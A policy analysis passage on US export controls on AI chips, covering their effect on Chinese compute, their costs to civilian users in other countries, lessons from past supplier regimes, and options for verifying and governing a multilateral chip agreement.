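American developers were ahead before October 2022, and they have advantages besides the controls. Freedom Frequency mentions their higher revenue, which pays the salaries that draw talented engineers, including many from China. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories were short of compute because of both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alibaba could not have matched Microsoft's purchases on that budget even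 without export controls.

The effects of export controls are hard to separate from those of limited financing, because investors have less reason to fund a data center if its owner can't buy the best chips. The Chinese government has also limited imports itself, as it seems to have done with the H20, and the purchases it blocked don't count as a success for US controls.

The ratio of American to Chinese compute can also be misleading. If China's compute doubled in a year while America's quadrupled, that ratio would double. This would be enough to keep America ahead, but not necessarily enough for non-proliferation, because China would still have more compute than before.

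Judging the controls requires knowing how much compute China would have had without them, which analysts have to model because nobody can observe it. Rhodium Group compares two future policies. Under the looser one, Chinese firms would rent chips through the large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the United States would enforce its rules on smuggling and remote access and stop licensing H200s. In 2027 the United States would have 7 times as much compute as Chinese firms under the looser policy and 12 times as much under the stricter one. If the American total were the same in both cases, the stricter policy would leave Chinese firms with about 40 percent less compute than the looser policy would.

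By 2030 the result depends heavily on Chinese factories.

| American advantage in 2030 | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger advantage in either column, but the choice of policy may affect which column applies. Those who want to sell more chips argue that controls push Chinese buyers towards Huawei and so help its production grow. If strict enforcement led to fast growth and looser rules would have led to slow growth, the cells to compare would be the bottom right and the top left. Both are 5, so strict enforcement would not have increased the US advantage by 2030.

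That is an extreme case. Beijing was funding a domestic chip industry long before 2022, so production would probably grow somewhat under either policy. And if Somala and Bye are right about lithography, extra orders can't get Huawei the machines it lacks. The controls have therefore probably reduced China's compute and will probably keep doing so for several years. While enforcement stays weak, though, the reduction is probably much smaller than the strict case suggests. Their effect on what Chinese models can do is far less certain.

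### The data that would settle it

To judge whether the controls slow China, officials first need a count of the advanced chips there, by type and date of arrival. Location checks like those the Chip Security Act would require could help, and Tavenner describes growing interest in them among American policymakers. But the checks would cover only chips sold after the requirement began and would reveal little about the million or so that may already be in China. For rented chips, officials would need data center records of how much compute each Chinese customer used. Licence applications under the November rule should supply some of this information, but only for customers above the rule's threshold.

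Researchers would also need to know how many chip-hours went into training each leading Chinese model, on which chips, and how much of the training text came from American models. DeepSeek published its chip-hours for V3, but developers have little reason to publish evidence that they used banned hardware or broke a supplier's terms. American companies could contribute records of suspected distillation. A laboratory could also estimate how much compute distillation saves by training two otherwise identical models, one with a stronger model's answers and one without, and measuring how much more compute the second needed to catch up.

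Estimating what would have happened without the controls requires comparing companies or periods that the controls affected differently. One such comparison will be possible after February 17, 2027, when the November rule's grace period for existing rentals ends. Some Chinese developers rent much of their compute abroad, while others rely more on chips they own. If the renters fell behind the owners after that date, the loss of compute would be the most likely cause. If both kept pace with American models and the renters hadn't found chips elsewhere, compute would seem to matter less than supporters of the controls believe.

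Comparing China with the United States over the same months would be less informative about the controls, because other things are changing too. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months, and lists both the export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. If the gap does widen in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the chip restrictions and how much to companies blocking the copying of their models.

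## What the controls cost civilian users in other countries

Chip controls harm a civilian user only if that user would otherwise have had the chips. A new US licence requirement doesn't affect a hospital in Nairobi that can't afford a server, but a company that already has a finished building and a power contract may have to wait months for its chips. Measuring the harm therefore requires separating the effect of the controls from the effects of price, electricity and a shortage of skilled staff.

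### How compute is spread across countries

Epoch AI estimates that countries other than the United States and China have together acquired less than a fifth of the world's AI compute since 2022. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centers specialized for AI.

Export controls can't explain most of this pattern. Between late 2023 and November 2026, a locally owned company in Kenya, Ghana or Peru could ordinarily buy H100s without an American licence, just as one in Malaysia could. Malaysia approved 117 data center projects, while most of Africa and Latin America had no large AI data centers. A thousand H100s cost $34 million at $34,000 each, and they draw about 1.4 megawatts continuously. Few companies in poor countries can raise that much money, and even fewer have a reliable supply of that much electricity.

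The United Arab Emirates has plenty of both, but it has needed licences for advanced chips since 2023. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes how American officials took months to help broker a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and the wait for licences frustrated the company and the Emiratis. In May 2025 President Trump announced a much larger chip agreement with the Emirates, but the Commerce Department did not authorize sales to G42 itself until November. The controls clearly caused delay here, though officials had a security reason, since G42 had earlier worked closely with Chinese suppliers.

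The controls probably matter most to countries that are rich enough to build large data centers but whose ties to the United States are not close enough to exempt them from licensing. SIPRI reports something similar about peaceful technology in general. Recent analyses treat suppliers' restrictions as one obstacle among many, and often find that sanctions matter more than export controls.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

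The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips almost freely, while arms-embargoed countries would have remained shut out. Buyers in all other countries, the middle tier, would have faced numerical caps.

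The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in the rule that the world could not get the full economic and social benefits of advanced AI unless approved foreign organizations could obtain large quantities of chips, or the models themselves. To limit the harm to civilian users, it restricted very large purchases and left small ones mostly unrestricted.

The rule set its caps in total processing performance (TPP), so the number of chips a buyer could get depended on the model.

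| Limit for middle-tier countries | TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, each year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| One country that signed an agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 |

Cloud companies that met strict security standards could exceed the national caps, but a large provider could still put no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

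The exemption for small orders would have spared most civilian buyers. The White House said that the great majority of orders, especially those from universities, hospitals and research bodies, were for fewer than 1,700 H100s and would not count towards a country's cap. The hypothetical Malaysian company could have bought its 1,000 H100s without a licence. The Carnegie Endowment thought the exemption was too generous, because a smuggler could set up several shell companies and order 1,700 chips through each. It suggested starting with a limit of about 300 chips, which would still cover most university laboratories.

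The national cap of 50,000 chips did not vary with population, so it allowed one chip for every 120 people in Singapore and one for every 29,000 in India. Carnegie judged the cap sufficient for much commercial use in most countries, since most data centers hold far fewer than 50,000 such chips, but expected India to reach it quickly.

Several partners, including India and Israel, objected to being in the middle tier, which also covered Switzerland, Portugal and Poland. A Polish company would have faced a cap that a German competitor in the EU single market would not. A government could negotiate a higher cap, but the rule contained no procedure for moving a country into the top tier.

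Shekhar, who works for India's software industry association, complained that the rule restricted about 150 countries with nearly three-quarters of the world's people. Shekhar accepted controls on China, and on countries that help it evade them, if the United States used evidence to identify those countries. The population figure exaggerates the likely harm, because most people in the middle tier lived in countries that were far below their cap. The demand for evidence has proved more justified, because the United States gave little evidence for its choice of five countries in 2026.

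The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and formally removed it in November 2026. So the rule never blocked a shipment, although some buyers may have changed their plans during the four months when they expected it to apply.

### The five countries added in November 2026

Small buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face stricter controls under the November rule than they would have under the Diffusion Rule, because even a university buying 200 used H100s now needs a licence.

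The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the risk of diversion in these countries "unacceptable". But according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), officials will review applications case by case, so a civilian buyer with a clear purpose can reasonably hope for approval. The buyer would still lose time, pay for the paperwork, and be unable to promise its own customers a delivery date.

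American-owned companies are exempt, so much of this burden falls on local ones. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, expects a two-tier market in Singapore. Queiroz points out that Brazil's government offers incentives to companies that build data centers, but Brazilian firms that accept the incentives may now face obstacles that American competitors do not.

The controls will probably hurt the owners of data centers more than the people who use them. A hospital in São Paulo can analyze its scans on chips that Microsoft owns as well as on chips that a Brazilian company owns. The hospital might eventually pay more if Microsoft's local competitors gave up. A government that wants its own computing infrastructure would have a stronger complaint than the hospital.

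Brazil's planned public supercomputer is the clearest example of such a complaint. The government intends to spend 1 billion reais on the machine, which may need thousands of AI chips. Officials told Folha that the purchase would depend on White House approval, because Nvidia and AMD are the main suppliers of the technology in the tender (*Compra de supercomputador de IA por Lula dependerá de aval*, 2026). Queiroz notes that the new requirement applies to private buyers and public institutions alike. A licence seems likely, since inspectors could easily visit a national laboratory, but Brazilian scientists could wait months for a machine that nobody suspects of serving China.

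The governments' first reactions were cautious. Singapore's ministries defended the country's reputation and said they were exploring how to arrange "trusted access" for Singapore companies. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be a hub for moving American chips to China and would examine data centers more closely (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it would affect investment. All three had voted for China's peaceful uses resolution in 2024, but their responses to an actual restriction were mostly about smuggling and business.

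### Data centers that may not be built

Three weeks after the rule took effect, there is almost no data on cancelled or delayed projects, so the best available figures measure exposure to the rule. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32 percent of live data center capacity in the four Southeast Asian countries has Chinese owners or tenants. The share could be as high as 63 percent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. In Malaysia and Thailand, the estimated share exceeds 45 percent.

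Garcia Herrero expects the rule to slow the growth of data centers in the region. Banks have relied on rent from Chinese tenants when deciding to lend, and an operator that loses such a tenant may struggle to finance its next building. Local banks are the largest known lenders, with 31 percent of the $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, so part of the loss could fall on people who never use AI.

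Local users may benefit in the short run. If Alibaba gives up 5,000 chips in Johor, the operator must rent them to someone else, perhaps at a lower price. Garcia Herrero suggests watching rental prices, cancelled leases and Malaysia's server imports. If rental prices fell while imports held steady, local users would be gaining. If imports also fell, the gain would last only until the existing chips became outdated.

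Much of the capacity was meant for users abroad. Souza argues in *Data center no Brasil* that the rule targets processing that Brazil wants to sell to other countries, as at TikTok's planned data center. Losing that business would reduce jobs and investment in Brazil but would not stop a Brazilian doctor or teacher from using AI.

### What licensing figures leave out

Governments often answer complaints that export controls prevent peaceful uses of technology with licensing statistics. In the 2024 UN debate, according to SIPRI, they mostly discussed what share of trade the controls cover and how many licences officials issue or refuse. American controls look mild by these measures. The Wall Street Journal reported that less than half a percent of American exports to China in 2020 needed a licence, and that officials approved 94 percent of applications to export technology there.

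Those figures predate the chip rules, and an approval rate leaves out everyone who did not apply. Suppose 100 Brazilian companies want advanced chips. Fifty don't apply because they think a licence is too slow or uncertain, and officials approve 47 of the other 50 applications. The approval rate is 94 percent, but 53 of the 100 companies get no chips. An approval can also come too late to be useful, or with conditions that the buyer can't meet.

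A high refusal rate would be equally hard to interpret. It could mean that officials were blocking hospitals, or that smugglers were filing most of the applications. To measure the harm to civilian users, BIS would need to publish decisions and waiting times by country and type of buyer, and someone would have to survey companies that never applied. American statistics also count a licence as an approval even if the chips never arrive. Under the January 2026 policy on H200s, for example, Washington approved exports to China, but Chinese officials held back the imports.

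### Do export controls increase trade?

Some governments argue that export controls don't measurably harm development. According to SIPRI, they rely on studies that link having such controls with more trade in high technology.

One could plausibly cause the other, since a supplier may sell more readily to a country whose customs officers can stop the goods from going elsewhere. Malaysia's own permits for re-exporting American chips should in principle have reassured Washington, but they didn't keep the country off the list.

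But the correlation could easily arise without any such effect. Heavy trade in technology might lead countries to adopt controls, or wealth might explain both, because rich countries can afford advanced imports and trained licensing officers. A better study would follow countries before and after they adopted controls and compare them with similar countries that had not. Even then, countries that expected their technology trade to grow might adopt controls first, so researchers would have to check whether the growth began before the controls did.

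The correlation also concerns countries that adopt controls on their own exports, whereas recipient states are asking about controls that others impose on them. Brazil's complaint, for example, is about American controls on what it can import. A country could benefit from adopting its own export controls and still lose from another country's.

### Researchers, students and rented chips

A university in Jakarta or São Paulo can rent as many chips as it can pay for, because the limit on renting doesn't apply to it. This removes much of the licence requirement's burden on civilian users in the five countries. Renting is less suitable for confidential patient records or other data that by law must stay in the country. The Carnegie Endowment cites such laws as one reason American cloud companies build data centers abroad, and the exemption for those companies should let them keep building them.

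For most students, price is a bigger obstacle than the export controls, and they would face it whatever the export rules were. A project that uses eight H100s for a week takes 1,344 chip-hours, which costs about $4,000 at $3 per chip-hour. That is more than the average person in India or Kenya earns in a year.

Researchers in China can rent chips too, within the limit. A project using eight H100s takes up about 1 percent of it, so a Chinese university could run more than 90 such projects at once in a single data center. A Chinese student at a university in California can ordinarily use the university's chips, because the chip rules mainly control where hardware goes and which companies it serves. The limit is a real barrier only for very large projects, such as training a general-purpose model to compete with the best ones.

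Chinese consumers probably lose more from the controls than Chinese students do. The companies most affected run shops, video apps and chatbots, and with fewer chips they have to ration their services, charge more or offer weaker models. The exemption for recommender systems protects some of these uses but not chatbots or translation. Supporters of tight controls may think this loss of peaceful use is justified, but it probably affects far more people than the licence requirement does in the other five countries.

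In countries under American sanctions, researchers can lose access to tools unrelated to advanced chips. GitHub, the main website where programmers share code, restricted accounts in Iran in 2019 because of sanctions. It restored full service only after obtaining an American licence in January 2021. Raising the threshold for rented chips would not help an Iranian student whom a cloud company already refuses to serve.

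The November rule could lead to similar refusals in China. Garekar writes that data centers in Singapore will have to audit the direct and indirect ownership of their clients. Checking a small laboratory may take as much work as checking a large company, but the laboratory brings in far less money. An operator might therefore turn away all Chinese customers, including a student who wants to rent eight chips for a week and is legally allowed to.

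## Whether a larger group would make the controls stronger or weaker

Bringing more countries into the group that sets the controls could help catch smugglers, but it could also add leaks and vetoes. Governments have run export control groups since 1949, and the record of these groups supports parts of both arguments.

### What a small group with a shared enemy achieved

Nearly all of CoCom's members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and each could veto another member's sale. Both conditions should have made CoCom better able than most small groups to keep technology from a rival.

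CoCom's effect is hard to measure. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for the controls on China, cites Maurice Mountain, who directed export controls at the Pentagon. In 1978 Mountain estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and neither separates CoCom's effect from other causes.

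Another cause was the Soviet economy's poor use of the technology it got. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, from the American diplomats' association AFSA, describes a 1975 survey in which 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. Chinese companies are much better at using what they buy. Galeev and Sastry nonetheless conclude that CoCom worked. They think its main failure was losing track of goods after the sale, because the United States was the only member that controlled re-exports.

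Members were most disciplined in the 1960s, when they had agreed on a narrow list of items with military value. During the détente of the 1970s, they granted thousands of exceptions each year. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines that helped its shipyards make quieter submarine propellers. Even among these close allies, cheating by one country's firms encouraged cheating by another's. Toshiba had refused the sale at first, but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

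Members of a supplier group aimed at China would start with less in common than CoCom's members did. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct military threat from China. But today's suppliers could copy one of CoCom's strengths by applying decisions to every member at once. The United States has often announced controls before its partners did, and Chinese companies have used the delay to stockpile.

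CoCom ended because its members no longer shared an enemy, not because it had grown too large. By 1993, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, they wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology. Russia became a founding member of the group that replaced CoCom.

### How Wassenaar's members got around Russia

Russia has used Wassenaar's consensus rule to block additions to the list, and several major proposals have failed since 2022. The other 41 members can't easily remove Russia. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* explains that the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and that any attempt would need a unanimous vote, including Russia's.

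The other members got around the veto by discussing controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing at Wassenaar and then adopting them nationally. In 2024, France adopted its controls in February, Britain in March, Canada in June, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan in September. The American rule also let exporters send certain items without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries, nine of them in Europe, already qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies involved.

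Acting outside the Wassenaar Arrangement let governments adopt stricter controls. Mondaq's *The UK continues to expand its controls on emerging technologies* points out that the sweeping American controls of December 2024 would have been hard to pass there. But national lists leave gaps. Within the EU, a company can freely move a machine from a country that controls its export to one that doesn't, and export it from there.

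The EU has since closed some of these gaps. In September 2026 the European Commission added more chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to the common EU list, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update reflected decisions that Wassenaar and two of the other regimes had taken in 2025, so Russia's obstruction had not stopped Wassenaar's work altogether. It also included extra commitments that EU countries had accepted within Wassenaar. The process is slow, though. The update was officially published on November 19, 2026, at least ten months after the regimes' decisions, according to *Check your material master* by the trade software company AEB.

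Wassenaar's breadth still has some value. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel aren't members, but they have adopted similar controls. Because the Wassenaar list doesn't name an enemy, a government can copy it without taking sides. Many would be more reluctant to copy a list aimed openly at China, and CSIS reports that European governments also want to avoid such a list.

American absence may have become as serious a problem as Russian obstruction. In March 2025, according to SIPRI, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and "significantly curtailed staff-level engagement with foreign governments". A larger group would do little for enforcement if the United States, which has the most influence over chips and much of the intelligence about smuggling, stayed away.

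### What China and India did to the nuclear suppliers' rules

China's record in the Nuclear Suppliers Group gives the most direct evidence of how it behaves as a member of a regime.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a rule against most nuclear trade with countries that lack full safeguards, including Pakistan. When China joined in 2004, it told the other members that it would finish a second reactor it had already promised Pakistan at Chashma. A few years later it agreed to build two more there, arguing that its earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. American officials disagreed, but the group had no way to settle the dispute, and both of the additional reactors were running by 2017.

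The United States had already weakened the same rule by persuading the group to make its 2008 exception for India. In return, India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. The exception left American diplomats in a weak position to object to Chinese sales to Pakistan. India applied for full membership in 2016. China has blocked the application, saying that the group first needs common criteria for countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

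Admitting a rival did not destroy the group. Its most powerful founding member damaged the central rule at least as much as the rival did, though openly and with everyone's consent. International inspectors still check the reactors that India and Pakistan import. The group's main weakness was that nobody could rule on whether an old contract justified a new sale. A chip group would face the same problem, because a country such as Malaysia would join with Chinese tenants already in its data centers. The members could list those tenants' contracts before admitting the country and set an end date for each.

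SIPRI suggested in 2026 that members of the other three regimes might review China's stalled applications. China had lost interest as the applications dragged on. SIPRI hopes small steps towards membership would encourage China to give up national controls that go beyond the agreed lists, such as those on critical minerals.

In a study for the Dutch government, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues conclude that China built its export control system mainly for deterrence and coercion in economic conflicts, so it may not want a narrower list. Joining Wassenaar would also give China a veto over new entries. The veto would do less harm now than it once would have, because Russia already blocks new entries, and China could not use it against the American chip rules, which are national. The greater risk may be that China would see the information members share about suspicious buyers, some of whom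 could be working for the Chinese army.

### Where the comparison with nuclear material breaks down

Proposals for a chip treaty often use the nuclear one as a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of 20 ways to control chips, finds similarities with nuclear technology. Both have civilian and military uses, are expensive, and depend on a few suppliers. Inspectors can also count chips, much as they weigh uranium.

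Nuclear inspectors have two advantages that chip inspectors would lack. The material they look for is scarce and gives off radiation that border detectors can pick up. Uranium's enrichment level also reveals a good deal about its purpose. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons use about 90 percent, so an inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90 percent at a power plant knows something is wrong.

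No such amount exists for chips. Companies make them by the millions, and a chip looks the same whether it is used to analyze X-rays or to find weaknesses in a power grid's software. A forbidden training run produces a file that its owner can copy and send abroad before an inspector arrives.

The short life of chips helps inspectors because a country that cheated once would have to keep cheating to stay near the frontier, whereas plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years. But better algorithms let old chips do more, so a treaty that fixed its limits in 2026 might cover the wrong data centers by 2030.

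### What inspectors would have to check

How hard verification is depends on what the members agree to. Suppose Malaysia could buy chips without American licences as long as the chips stayed in the country and Chinese companies rented no more than the November 2026 rule allows. Inspectors would have to find out where the chips were and who was using them. They could start with today's methods, by counting chips, installing cameras and comparing customer contracts with payments. A Chinese customer might still hide behind a local company, and Malaysian investigators could help most by exposing such arrangements.

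A limit on training large models would be much harder to verify, because inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The operator records what each chip did, and inspectors rerun a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. They then check whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

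The invented Malaysian company with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 690,000, the remaining 30,000 would be about 1 percent of what DeepSeek reported using to train V3. A hundred similar data centers could hide 3 million chip-hours between them, enough to train V3 if they could work on the same model over ordinary internet connections. Such training is getting easier. Ansari cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across several continents at normal internet speeds. Those models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the method will scale to the largest ones.

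Scher and Thiergart suggest another option, which is to let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. The group could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any of the operator's code.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers made about half of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. An agreement could therefore aim to control who trains the largest models, but not who does research on how to train them.

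### Registries, location checks and limits inside the chip

Hardware could do some of the inspectors' work. Ansari rates most of the simpler tools as usable now or soon, but those most needed for a treaty on training are still at the research stage.

| Measure | What it would do | Readiness, according to Ansari | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Confirm which chips are in a building | Usable now | Needs many staff and isn't continuous |
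| Registry | Record who should have each chip | Near term | Can't show that the record is true |
| Customer checks | Identify who rents the chips | Near term | A customer can split its work between providers |
| Location check | Show roughly where a chip is | Near term, using software | Someone may extract the chip's secret key |
| Usage meter | Count a chip's calculations | Needs research | No working prototype |
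| Off-switch | Stop or slow a chip without a valid permit | Needs research | Tampering, and political resistance |

A registry and a location check work best together. The registry would list a chip as belonging in Johor, and the timed signals envisaged in the Chip Security Act would show whether it was still in the region. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers around the world and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. An owner could take a chip offline to avoid the check, but inspectors could use the missing response to decide where to look.

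Usage meters would take much longer. The H100 already has counters that track its calculations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's internal software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and another four years before enough new chips contained them. That points to the early 2030s at the earliest. By then, China may make more of its own chips, which would give suppliers less power to insist on the feature.

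Ansari argues that the features don't have to be unbreakable, as long as breaking them costs a company or smuggler more than obeying the rules. Even a government could not easily open and alter thousands of chips one by one without leaving evidence. It could do more damage by planting a flaw at the factory, because the flaw would affect every chip in a production run.

Suppliers could reward buyers who accept these features. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga proposed changing the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders. In countries with a high risk of smuggling, the yearly limit for each company would fall from 1,700 H100s to 200, but would stay at 1,700 for chips with approved security features. That rule is gone, but BIS could apply the same idea to the five countries in the November rule by exempting chips with working location checks, whether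 their owner was American or Malaysian. Burga would not extend the offer to China or Russia, because their governments have the means and motive to defeat the checks.

### Who would hold the switch

In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, technology policy researcher Jai Vipra objects that on-chip controls would let the supplier keep controlling a chip after selling it. Vipra expects governments to extend their use beyond the original purpose, as police forces did with facial recognition. Buyers also could not tell whether the United States had added a backdoor or was making chips without the controls for itself.

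An off-switch would greatly increase a supplier's power, because the supplier could disable chips a country already has as well as withhold new ones. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip whose permit expires drops to 1 percent of its normal speed. At that speed, the Malaysian company's 1,000 H100s would do the work of ten. A supplier could refuse to renew the permits because of a tariff dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no comparable power to shut down a reactor remotely.

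The prospect of a remote switch could drive buyers away. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. Vipra points to growing investment in RISC-V, a free standard for chip design, by governments that want to depend less on foreign suppliers. A remote switch would give those governments another reason to seek alternatives to Nvidia, though they are far from replacing it.

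Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on security features for AI chips, suggest dividing control of the hardware by having two rival blocs each make a security processor for the same chip. The chip would work only if the two processors agreed, so neither bloc could exploit a hidden flaw in its own processor. A country in neither bloc could trust the chip as long as it believed the two blocs weren't colluding.

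Aarne and Petrie would also have independent staff take apart about one device in every thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. With 5,000, the chance would be more than 99 percent.

Vipra argues that trust has to come before an agreement and that a chip can't create it. This is a strong objection to this design, since governments that could build a security processor together would already have overcome much of their distrust. The objection is weaker for a check that can only report a chip's location. Malaysia could accept one without giving anyone the power to turn off its data centers, and could ask for the results to go to its own officials as well as to Washington.

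### Voting and membership rules that could help

Adding members would help with enforcement, which was CoCom's weakest area. About six governments control most of the chip supply, so most new members would be countries that receive chips. They could provide customs records, site visits and prosecutions. But a group of forty governments is much worse at writing a technical list, as Wassenaar's members have found.

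A group could therefore have suppliers set the technical thresholds, which must be updated as new chips appear. All members would decide what conditions a country must meet to buy chips without individual licences, and whether it has met them.

Suppliers would still need to act quickly against smuggling. The group could let them restrict a member immediately, with the restriction ending after six months unless the whole group renewed it. Under this rule, Washington could have imposed the November licence requirement on Malaysia without warning smugglers, but would have had to persuade other members to renew it by May 2027. The group would also have to forbid suppliers from reimposing a restriction as soon as it expired.

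If renewing a restriction required consensus, a country such as Malaysia could veto a restriction on itself. A simple majority would let recipients outvote suppliers. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 addressed a similar imbalance by giving exporting and importing countries 1,000 votes per group and requiring a majority in each. A chip group could do the same for suppliers and recipients, and exclude the restricted country from the vote. If the two sides disagreed, an outside inspection could decide the matter. Without that step, if restrictions expired by default, recipients could protect a smuggling hub by voting no, and if restrictions stayed in force by default, suppliers could keep one indefinitely.

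The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a very large group can act without consensus. Its 193 members can decide important matters by a two-thirds vote. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, despite Russian opposition. A surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. But Scher notes that no member has ever requested one.

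Countries could join in stages. A country might begin by sharing customs data and admitting inspectors, then get a vote after passing its first assessment. Two-thirds of the members could suspend a country for serious violations, a power that Wassenaar lacks.

The United States could also widen cooperation without creating a new body. Its 2024 exception for countries with equivalent controls could be extended to cover AI chips and to include recipients that run their own permits and inspections. This would be quick, and no partner could veto another's admission. But Washington alone would judge which controls were equivalent, so Malaysia would get easier access to chips but have no say in that decision.

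A formal group would require more from the United States, which could leave if it lost a vote and take much of the chip supply with it. The other members would have to offer something it can't get alone, such as the right to inspect a data center in Johor at a day's notice. In return, the United States would have to drop the licence requirement after a clean inspection, even if it still wanted the leverage in trade talks.
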